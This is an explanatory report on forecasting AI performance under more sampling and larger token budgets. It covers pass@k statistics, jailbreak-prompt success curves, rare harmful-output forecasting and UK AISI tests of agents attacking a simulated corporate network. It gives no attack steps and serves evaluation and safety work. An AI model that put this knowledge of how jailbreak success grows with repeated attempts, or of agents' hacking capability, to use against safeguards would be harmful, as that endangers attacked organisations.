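The figures above assume that someone can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and a program's tests can usually do it for code. For the ordinary mathematics questions, the researchers used the answer key, which a real user would not have.

They also tried ways of selecting an answer without an answer key, such as taking the most common answer or the one a second model scored highest. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share that the best selection method answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

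*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that majority voting stalls because the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If a model gives one wrong answer 30% of the time and the right answer 5% of the time, more attempts only make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

An imperfect checker also limits how accurate repeated sampling can be. Suppose a user accepts the first answer that passes a test. Each attempt has a probability p of being correct and passing, and a probability q of being wrong but passing anyway. The accepted answer is then correct with probability p/(p + q), however many attempts the user allows. If p is 0.1% and q is 1%, this probability is about 9%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that a weak model with such a checker may never match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong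 one. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

Faulty checkers can also distort the measured curve. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions listed as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. The only GSM8K problem that the larger Llama model was never marked as solving had a wrong answer in the key. A curve may therefore flatten because of an error in the key, or keep rising because an attempt eventually passes an unreliable test by chance.

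Someone trying to break into a computer can almost always tell whether an attempt worked, so repeated attempts are a realistic strategy. Failed attempts may raise an alarm, however.

### Calculating pass@k

The usual measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the average probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt at one problem succeeds with probability p, then

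pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An evaluator does not know p, but can make n attempts and count the number of successes, c. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the standard estimate,

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Any such group has a probability (1 − p)^k of containing none, so the estimate is correct on average, which statisticians call unbiased. For a benchmark, the evaluator averages it over all problems.

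Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the first formula gives too low a result on average. With one success in 10 attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 41%, while the unbiased estimate is 50%.

The unbiased estimate works only if k is no larger than n, because an evaluator cannot choose 1,000 attempts from 16. Estimating success for a larger k requires an assumption about how success probabilities vary between problems.

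### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than a single problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This decays exponentially with k, and for small p it is close to e^(−pk). If p is 1%, the model has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 attempts, but only a 0.004% chance of failing all of 1,000.

The same formula can also compare methods that cost different amounts. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, rank them by −ln(1 − p)/cost. Suppose a $1 agent run succeeds half the time and a five-cent single answer succeeds 5% of the time. Twenty single answers also cost $1, and there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. On 216 programming-contest problems, with up to $2 to spend on each, separate answers solved more problems than a single agent run at the same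 cost. These were self-contained puzzles with an automatic judge, whereas many software tasks need an agent that can explore files and run tests. Still, an evaluator who tests only one long run may underestimate what a model can achieve on a given budget.

#### Where the power law comes from

A benchmark contains problems with different values of p. The model soon solves the easy ones, so the problems still unsolved are harder on average as k rises. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can turn exponential decay in the failure rate on each problem into a power law for the average.

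Let f(p) be the density of problems with success probability p. The average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

R(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For large k, only problems with p near zero contribute much. Suppose that f(p) is close to A × p^(b − 1) there, for some positive constants A and b. Replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−pk) and substituting u = pk gives

R(k) ≈ A × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b − 1) e^(−u) du = A × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

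where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The unsolved share therefore follows a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows such a power law at large k, the density must have this form near zero.

As an example, take a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1)(1 − p)^(β − 1), and a smaller α puts more problems near zero. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives the unsolved share as a product of k fractions:

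R(k) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

If the probability p of solving a problem in one attempt follows a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the average p is one third, 10% of problems have p below 1%, and 1% have p below 0.01%. For large k, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is about 0.89/√k.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every problem has p = 1/3 | Unsolved if p follows the beta distribution |
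|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 0.9% |

The two benchmarks have the same score with one attempt but very different scores with 10. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) warns that putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula for one problem makes the forecast too optimistic.

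Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 MATH problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts, which try to get a model to produce content it should refuse. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with repeated attempts, while most of the average failure rates followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate on the jailbreaking prompts fell faster than any power law. The explanation accounts for this case too, because every prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average's fall.

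It does not explain why problems have this spread of difficulty. The researchers suggest two possible reasons, that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties and that people are more likely to publish neat power laws. Neither guarantees that the pattern holds for problems too hard to measure.

#### Where a log-linear trend comes from

A straight line on a logarithmic axis has a similar explanation. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The curve therefore roughly reflects how many problems there are at each level of difficulty.

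Suppose p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 100%, so that each tenfold range contains a fifth of the problems. Then pass@k is about 25% at 10 attempts, 45% at 100 and 65% at 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 percentage points because another fifth of the problems become likely to be solved at least once.

Now suppose that the hardest fifth of the problems is impossible. Pass@k at 1,000 attempts is then 64% instead of 65%, but at 100,000 attempts it is 80% instead of 98%. A hundredfold projection depends almost entirely on problems that the model has hardly begun to solve in the test.

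### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from a small sample

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making such projections. Three of them had helped develop the power-law explanation. The team had records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of jailbreaking prompts. They fitted each method to a much smaller sample, typically between one and 100 attempts per problem, and forecast pass@k for values of k from 10 to 1,000.

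#### Extending a straight line

The most common method plots −ln(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line. It did particularly badly and sometimes forecast success rates above 100%.

Ordinary regression assumes independent measurements with equal scatter, but all the points on a pass@k curve come from the same attempts, and their scatter differs from point to point. The larger problem is that a power law may appear only at large k. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.6/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term is larger at one attempt, but the second falls much more slowly and eventually becomes the larger, so the trend bends as the parachute nylon's did. A power law fitted to the unsolved shares at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.23% of problems will remain unsolved at 1,000. The true figure is 2.6%, 11 times as high.

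A line can work reasonably well over a shorter range. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a related formula to coding benchmark results from smaller models with up to 32 attempts. The average error was 2.8 percentage points on held-out results from larger models or more attempts.

#### Fitting the difficulties

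The other approach is to estimate the distribution of p and calculate pass@k from it. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted problems into bins by observed success rate and fitted a beta distribution to the number in each bin. On synthetic data, this method estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit. But Kazdan and colleagues found that the method put too many problems near p = 0, so its forecasts of success at large k were too low.

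They replaced the bins with a beta-binomial model, which calculates the probability of the actual counts. If p follows a beta distribution, the probability of s successes in b attempts is

C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The researchers choose the α and β that make the counts for all problems most probable. They then forecast

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

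Ten failures in 10 attempts make a small p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, more likely, but the problem still doesn't count as impossible. Similarly, a unit that survives a heat test is evidence of a longer life but doesn't establish exactly how long.

They also changed how they divided attempts among problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes or, if several are tied, to one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems soon stop receiving attempts, which leaves more for the hard ones that determine pass@k at large k. This adaptive sampling helps most when a benchmark has many easy problems and a few very hard ones. In one constructed example, half the problems had p = 0.3 and half were impossible. Equal sampling gave forecasts that were too high, because a few failures could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. Forecasts from adaptive sampling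 approached the true value of 50% much faster.

The table shows typical errors in another constructed example, with 64 problems, 256 attempts in total and a forecast for 1,000 attempts per problem. The figures are square roots of the reported mean squared errors.

| Method | Equal attempts per problem | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution fitted to bins | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

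This was an easy test for the beta-binomial model because its assumed formula was correct. The researchers drew the values of p from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. For some models on real benchmarks, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives', so its typical error was less than a third of theirs.

Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited attempts, the fitted beta distribution may give the wrong answer if the problems' real difficulties follow a different distribution. They also note that AI companies need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond the range the researchers could check. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an agent that learns from its earlier mistakes.

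Forecasting a new model's results adds another source of error. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted a large model's GSM8K results from versions trained with less compute. They needed results from a version with at least about a hundredth of the target's training compute for k = 1 and k = 100, and about a thirtieth for k = 10,000, where the errors were also larger.

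### What no number of extra problems can reveal

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* reports that a single beta distribution scored better than a mixture of several on a standard statistical criterion in 95% of fits to repeated tasks. This result alone does not justify forecasting with a single beta distribution, because Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that a good fit to n attempts per problem generally cannot establish pass@k for any k above n.

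With two attempts per problem, the probabilities of zero, one and two successes are (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p². Their averages over the benchmark depend only on the means of p and p². But pass@3 depends on the mean of (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p + 3p² − p³, which also involves the mean of p³. In general, n attempts per problem determine the means of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, called the first n moments of the distribution. When k is larger than n, pass@k also depends on higher moments.

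A small example shows how much this can matter. On benchmark A, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On benchmark B, half the problems have p = 21.1% and the other half have p = 78.9%. With three attempts per problem, both benchmarks give the same results: zero successes on a quarter of the problems, one on a quarter, two on a quarter and three on a quarter. Even with a million more problems, an evaluator could not tell the benchmarks apart from three attempts at each problem. With 100 attempts, about 1% of problems on A remain unsolved, compared with about one in 40 billion on B. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair that gives identical results for 64 attempts.

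Adding problems makes the counts more precise, but estimating the missing moments requires more attempts per problem. The theorem assumes that the problems are a random sample from a larger pool and that the attempts are independent. It has exceptions because some sets of moments fit only one distribution.

#### How wide the range is in practice

Singh and Singh then used Brown and colleagues' 10,000 recorded attempts per problem to see how much the missing information matters. For each benchmark, they calculated the smallest and largest shares of problems that could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, consistent with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per problem.

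| Model and benchmark | Unsolved at 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The upper and lower limits from 16 attempts differ by a factor of 1.5 on CodeContests and more than 2,600 for the larger model on MATH. In percentage points of success, however, the CodeContests range is the widest, at 27 points, while the larger model's MATH range covers less than eight. The factor is more useful for a developer who wants almost no failures, and the difference in points is more useful for someone estimating how many tasks an attacker could complete.

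The narrow ranges from 64 attempts assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of counts perfectly, as if from an unlimited number of problems. This assumption helps a lot on GSM8K, where all the remaining failure at 1,000 attempts comes from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. With perfect counts, this gap in difficulty determines the prediction almost exactly. But in a real test with 64 attempts, the model would have a 92% chance of never solving the hard problem. The evaluator would then see one unsolved problem and could not tell whether it was hard or impossible.

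Singh and Singh also give a 95% interval that accounts for the limited number of problems. With 16 attempts at each of the 128 MATH problems, the interval for the smaller model's unsolved share at 1,000 attempts typically runs from almost zero to 42%. The method is deliberately simple and uses only the number of problems without a success, so a better method could narrow the interval.

#### A warning band

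The problems most likely to make a forecast wrong are those with p between 1/k and 1/n, because the model will probably fail on them in n attempts but succeed within k. For a forecast from 16 attempts to 1,000, p for these problems ranges from 0.1% to 6.25%. Whenever k is 100 times n, this range spans a factor of 100.

A large share of failures in this band is a reason for caution, but it does not measure the uncertainty. At 64 attempts, the single hard GSM8K problem lies inside the band and accounts for all the failures, yet the calculated range is almost a single value. Singh and Singh also built artificial benchmarks with the same hard problems but different easy ones. The share of failures in the band stayed the same, while the relative width of the range varied by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

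#### How the beta-binomial forecasts compare

Singh and Singh fitted beta-binomial models to the results of 64 attempts, after slightly adjusting the observed rates so that no problem had a success probability of exactly zero. They forecast that the two models tested on MATH would leave 8.7% and 4.3% of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts, against reference values of 6.6% and 3.0%. On CodeContests, the forecast was 72.3% against 68.1%. On GSM8K, it was 0.001% against 0.21%, too low by a factor of about 200.

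These forecasts are good for many purposes. The predicted success rates were off by at most about four percentage points, at an extrapolation ratio of about 16. But the GSM8K error would matter a lot to someone who needed to know how often the model fails. A smooth beta distribution fitted to many easy problems did not account for one isolated hard problem.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful forecasts, but it limits what can support them. Singh and Singh recommend separately reporting the direct estimate up to n, the range of compatible values beyond n, and any fitted forecast, along with evidence of how well that forecast predicted held-out results.

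An evaluator can also divide the budget differently. With 16,000 attempts, they could make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems or 1,000 attempts at each of 16 problems. The second option estimates pass@1,000 directly, without a formula for the tail, but with only 16 problems the estimate's standard error could exceed 10 percentage points.

### Forecasting rare outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of extrapolation, namely how much worse the worst result gets as people send a model more queries. A test may use a thousand queries, while a deployed model receives billions.

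For each query, they measured the probability that the model produces a particular unwanted output. In most experiments, they calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, so they did not have to wait for the output to appear. This gives information about rare outputs before they occur, much as measuring a battery's resistance gives information about its failure before it fails.

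They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. They then fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of n, where one query in n scores at least that high. Under this fit, −ln p for the one-in-n query falls as a power of n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, gives some support for such a line in the far tail.

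For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has p = 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the one-in-10,000 query has p = 1% and the one-in-100,000 query has p = 10%. A test with 1,000 queries could find nothing worrying even though one query in 100,000 would have a 10% chance of causing trouble.

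Jones and colleagues tested forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries against results from 10,000 to 90,000. For misuse queries, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, an extrapolation ratio of 100, were within a factor of 10 of the true highest probability 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is better for safety than if most had been too low.

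For comparison, the researchers also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas the tail method used only the highest ten. In forecasts of how often a query would exceed a given probability, the normal distribution was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, and the tail method by a factor of six or seven. Most of the scores came from ordinary queries and provided little information about the rare ones being forecast.

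The tail method relies on only ten scores, and the test may not reach far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. When the method was used to choose between two models for generating attacks, its forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew with longer forecasts. All the tests drew later queries from the same source as earlier ones, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails.

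Later work has extended the idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were good, but the extrapolation ratio was only a little over two. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate.

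Applying the method to long agent tasks would be expensive. An agent can reach a goal by many routes, so an evaluator cannot calculate its chance of success from the probability of one particular text and would instead have to run each task many times. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with at least 100 outputs per query. They correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases. Running 1,000 agent tasks 100 times each, at $100 a run, would cost $10 million.

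## UK cyber tests at up to 100 million tokens

In 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, let AI agents use up to 50 million tokens on each of its hacking exercises and up to 100 million on a simulated company network. Each attempt was one long run, so these tests are closer to the projection Brown proposed than repeated sampling is. Success rates on the exercises rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against tokens on a logarithmic scale. The mix of tasks in a benchmark can produce such a line, so its slope is limited evidence about the agent.

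### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Stopping agents early used to have little effect on their measured performance. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether this was still true of models released up to November 2025, and published the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026.

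Each organisation used its own private exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In each turn, the model acts and reads the result. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's software condensed the earlier part of each run to let the agent continue. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older models did. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

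Few successes support the right-hand end of this curve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 71 of AISI's exercises, with five runs per model on each, so 8% is about six tasks. If agents solve those six reliably, the slope is about 11 points per tenfold increase in token budget. That implies a further gain of 23 points at 5 billion tokens, 100 times the tested budget. With so few tasks, the standard error of that gain is about nine points, even if the straight line is right.

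McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at the 50-million-token cap, but their threshold for improvement was low. They compared success rates at 25 million and 50 million tokens, converted the difference to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens, and treated anything below one percentage point as a plateau. With 355 runs per model, two successes after 25 million tokens are enough to clear the threshold, so a curve that is levelling off could easily be counted as still improving.

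The UK results at smaller budgets come from the same long runs, so METR's warning applies to them. An agent that knew it had only 2 million tokens might have worked differently.

Irregular also proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the token budget grows, this cost falls at first because agents begin to succeed, then rises because more tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The short runs would use 40 million tokens per success and the long ones roughly 120 to 160 million. But the short runs may solve only the easiest tasks repeatedly, so an attacker who needs a particular hard task done may have to pay for long runs.

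### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI also tested agents on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. The network is easier to attack than a well-protected company's because it has no active defenders and agents aren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The main score is the average number of steps an agent completes within 100 million tokens.

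No model finished all 32 steps with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true completion rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget.

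A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. McFadyen and colleagues found that this version's average score had levelled off by 100 million tokens, high but below the maximum. By July the best US models averaged 28.5 steps, according to a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A straight line fitted to those models' results would soon pass the maximum of 32 steps.

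AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An evaluator who had stopped both models at that step would have wrongly forecast about the same result for each. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Even for an agent that never stalls, the forecast depends heavily on the formula used to extrapolate. Suppose an agent reaches step 10 with 10 million tokens and step 16 with 100 million, an average of 15 million tokens per step. If each later step also takes 15 million, the agent finishes all 32 steps at 340 million tokens. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds six steps, it finishes at about 46 billion.

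For several models, AISI made 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but continued only five to 100 million. Designers of life tests do the opposite and put most units at the stress nearest normal use. AISI probably ran fewer long attempts because of cost, since a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. At that price, the $10 million that Brown thinks a state could spend would buy almost 12 trillion tokens, nearly 120,000 times AISI's limit. Even a correct projection over a hundredfold increase in tokens would cover less than half of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

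Prices vary widely between models, however. AISI put the same run at $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A run of 10 billion tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $120. Evaluators could afford to check hundredfold projections directly on a cheap model, if they could wait for the runs to finish. They would still have to assume that a method that worked for a weak model also works for a strong one.

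### Where the straight line comes from

In repeated sampling, an even spread of difficulties on a logarithmic scale gave a straight line, and the same can happen in long runs. Suppose that each task takes a fixed number of tokens, τ. At a budget of B tokens, the success rate is then the share of tasks with τ no larger than B. If the values of τ lie evenly on a logarithmic scale between τ_min and τ_max, the success rate in per cent is

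S(B) = 100 × (log₁₀ B − log₁₀ τ_min)/(log₁₀ τ_max − log₁₀ τ_min).

This is a straight line in log₁₀ B. If the tasks need between 10,000 and 1 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in budget adds 20 points, and each doubling adds six. In this model, a larger budget gives the agent time to finish longer tasks but does not improve its reasoning.

For any other mix of tasks, the slope at a given budget is the share of tasks per tenfold range at that point, so it depends on the evaluator's choice of tasks as well as on the agent. If the evaluator added 50 exercises solvable with fewer than 10,000 tokens to a suite of 100, the slope would fall from 20 points to 13 with no change in the agent.

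In practice, the tokens an agent needs for a task vary from run to run, so its chance of success on each task rises gradually with the budget, and the benchmark shows the average of these curves. If that variation is small compared with the differences between tasks, the average stays straight in the middle and rounds off at the ends. In repeated sampling, raising the chance of solving a problem from 10% to 90% takes 22 times as many attempts. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that tokens to success vary relatively little within a task in long runs, so they model each task separately. Outside cyber, *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that single tasks have irregular curves, but their average is a smooth S-shape on a logarithmic time axis.

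The derivation also shows that a line that is straight up to 50 million tokens will continue to 5 billion only if the suite has enough tasks that the agent can solve with budgets in between. When AISI described its suite in May 2026, the longest exercise took a human expert 12 hours. If such a task needs about 40 million tokens, the curve will flatten soon after 50 million because the suite has run out of tasks, even if the agent could solve much longer ones.

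### Using short tasks to stand in for long ones

Human working time might help to predict where a task lies on the token axis. AISI compared the two for 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed. The tokens followed a power law,

τ = c × H^b,

where H is the time a skilled person needs, c is a constant and b is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. With b = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long costs an agent twice as many tokens.

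This relationship could explain the straight line. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), each tenfold range of human time contains a third of them. A tenfold increase in tokens then adds 33 percentage points if b is 1 and 48 if b is 0.7.

It also resembles an acceleration model, with short tasks serving the same purpose as high-temperature tests. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the times humans take on the two tasks, raised to the power b. The table assumes that a one-hour task needs 3 million tokens.

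| Exponent b | Factor from 1 hour to 20 hours | Tokens for 20 hours | Factor from 1 hour to 100 hours | Tokens for 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 24 million | 25 | 75 million |
| 1.0 | 20 | 60 million | 100 | 300 million |
| 1.4 | 66 | 200 million | 630 | 1.9 billion |

The last row allows for a possible misreading of the published exponent. AISI also estimates roughly that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. That is about a 1,000-fold rise from a minute to an hour, whereas an exponent of 1 implies only a 60-fold rise. The rough figures may describe typical runs instead of those that use the fewest tokens. Or the published exponent may describe how human time rises with tokens, in which case tokens rise with human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4.

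"The Last Ones", which represents 20 hours of human work, needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens. That is consistent with the estimates in the second and third rows and only slightly above the one in the first. This is a weak check, because one task is not enough to determine the exponent. At 100 hours, the estimates differ by a factor of 25.

The data used to fit the power law could also bias it in either direction. The plot omits tasks that no agent solved, although some may only need more tokens than the cap allowed. Omitting them makes long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do, much as omitting the surviving units shortened the predicted life of Device-A. But agents solve short tasks many times, and the successful run with the lowest token count is likely to have used unusually few tokens, which makes the exponent too high.

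The larger problem is that the formula predicts the budget needed for success but not the probability of success. Suppose an agent completes 95% of one-hour tasks, and a 100-hour job consists of 100 such tasks in a row with no chance to repair a failure. The agent would finish the job 0.6% of the time, or 90% of the time if it completed 99.9% of the one-hour tasks. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator would need about 3,000 one-hour runs without a failure to show 99.9% reliability. Real agents can often go back and fix mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but tests on short tasks do not measure how well agents fix mistakes over 100 hours.

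The power law is therefore most useful for choosing a token budget. If a 20-hour task probably needs between 24 million and 200 million tokens, a failure at 2.5 million is almost no evidence of what the agent can or can't do.

### Why 20 times the tokens gave seven times the horizon

AISI summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, a measure that METR introduced. The 80% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes with 80% probability. AISI estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are expert estimates.

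For the most capable current agents, the 80% horizon is roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If tokens were the only limit, this 20-fold increase in budget would raise the horizon to 40 hours with b = 1, or about 144 hours with b = 0.7.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from comparing different quantities. The power law uses the success that took the fewest tokens by any agent, whereas the horizon requires success in four attempts out of five, so the budget must cover slow runs as well as quick ones. If the gap in token use between slow and quick runs widens on long tasks, the horizon rises less than the power law implies.

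Lack of ability is another likely cause. At 2.5 million tokens, many runs fail because the agent runs out of budget, and these runs succeed when given more tokens. Once most of them succeed, the remaining failures are on tasks that the agent cannot do reliably at any budget.

These two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If slow runs are the whole cause and the same pattern continues, increasing the token budget another 20-fold, to 1 billion, would raise the horizon sevenfold again, to almost 100 hours. If the agent fails a fifth of 14-hour tasks because it lacks the ability to do them, the horizon would stay at about 14 hours. Evaluators could start to tell which explanation is right by checking whether failed runs at 50 million tokens were still making progress when they stopped.

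If the published exponent describes human time as a function of tokens, it leaves little unexplained. Twenty raised to the power 0.7 is about eight, which would give a horizon of 16 hours.

The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. In May only six tasks in the suite took experts eight hours or more, and AISI wrote that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap because agents succeeded so often. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task tested, so the estimate is already extrapolated from shorter tasks, even before anyone projects it to a larger budget.

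### Longer tasks or more tokens for the same work

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguished between larger tasks and higher spending on the same task, and used the term "inference scaling" only for the second.

In AISI's results, a two-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens works out to 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work, and a 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens works out to about 3.6 million per hour. The 20-fold increase in tokens therefore combines tasks that are seven times as long with almost three times as many tokens per hour of work.

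Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, and then much faster as tasks near the limit of the agent's ability. For work that is easy to check, he suggests eight times the compute might double the horizon. That figure is a guess, and his charts use invented data.

Two months earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had used a METR chart in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* to work out what agents actually cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that the longest tasks agents can do might at first be too expensive to be practical.

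One way to compare these figures is by elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon rises when the budget rises by 1%. It equals the logarithm of the horizon's growth factor divided by the logarithm of the budget's growth factor. METR notes that elasticity is constant if returns follow a power law. An elasticity of 1 means the cost per hour of human work stays the same. Ord calls the point where elasticity falls to 1 an agent's sweet spot and the point where it falls to 0.1 its saturation point. The table includes a separate test by Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In that test, five times the tokens raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

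| Case | Increase in budget | Increase in horizon | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, cyber (The Decoder) | 5 times | 3.4 times | 0.76 |
| Most capable agents, cyber (AISI) | 20 times | 7 times | 0.65 |
| One recent model, cyber (AISI) | 20 times | 6 times | 0.60 |
| Hypothetical agent (Redwood Research) | 8 times | 2 times | 0.33 |
| GPT-5, software (Ord) | 25 times | 2.7 times | 0.31 |

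All the values are below 1, which supports Ord's point that an agent's longest tasks cost more per hour. His dollar figures are less certain. He had data on only a few models and suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. He also divided the spending limit by the horizon, although most runs stop well before the limit. In AISI's March tests, the average run cost $10, but the most expensive cost several times as much.

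Recent cyber runs look much cheaper. At AISI's price for Opus 4.6, 50 million tokens cost about $43, or about $3 per hour of human work at a 14-hour horizon. The most capable agents may cost more per token, but ten times the price would still be only about $30 an hour. An attacker would therefore have little financial reason to stop at AISI's budgets.

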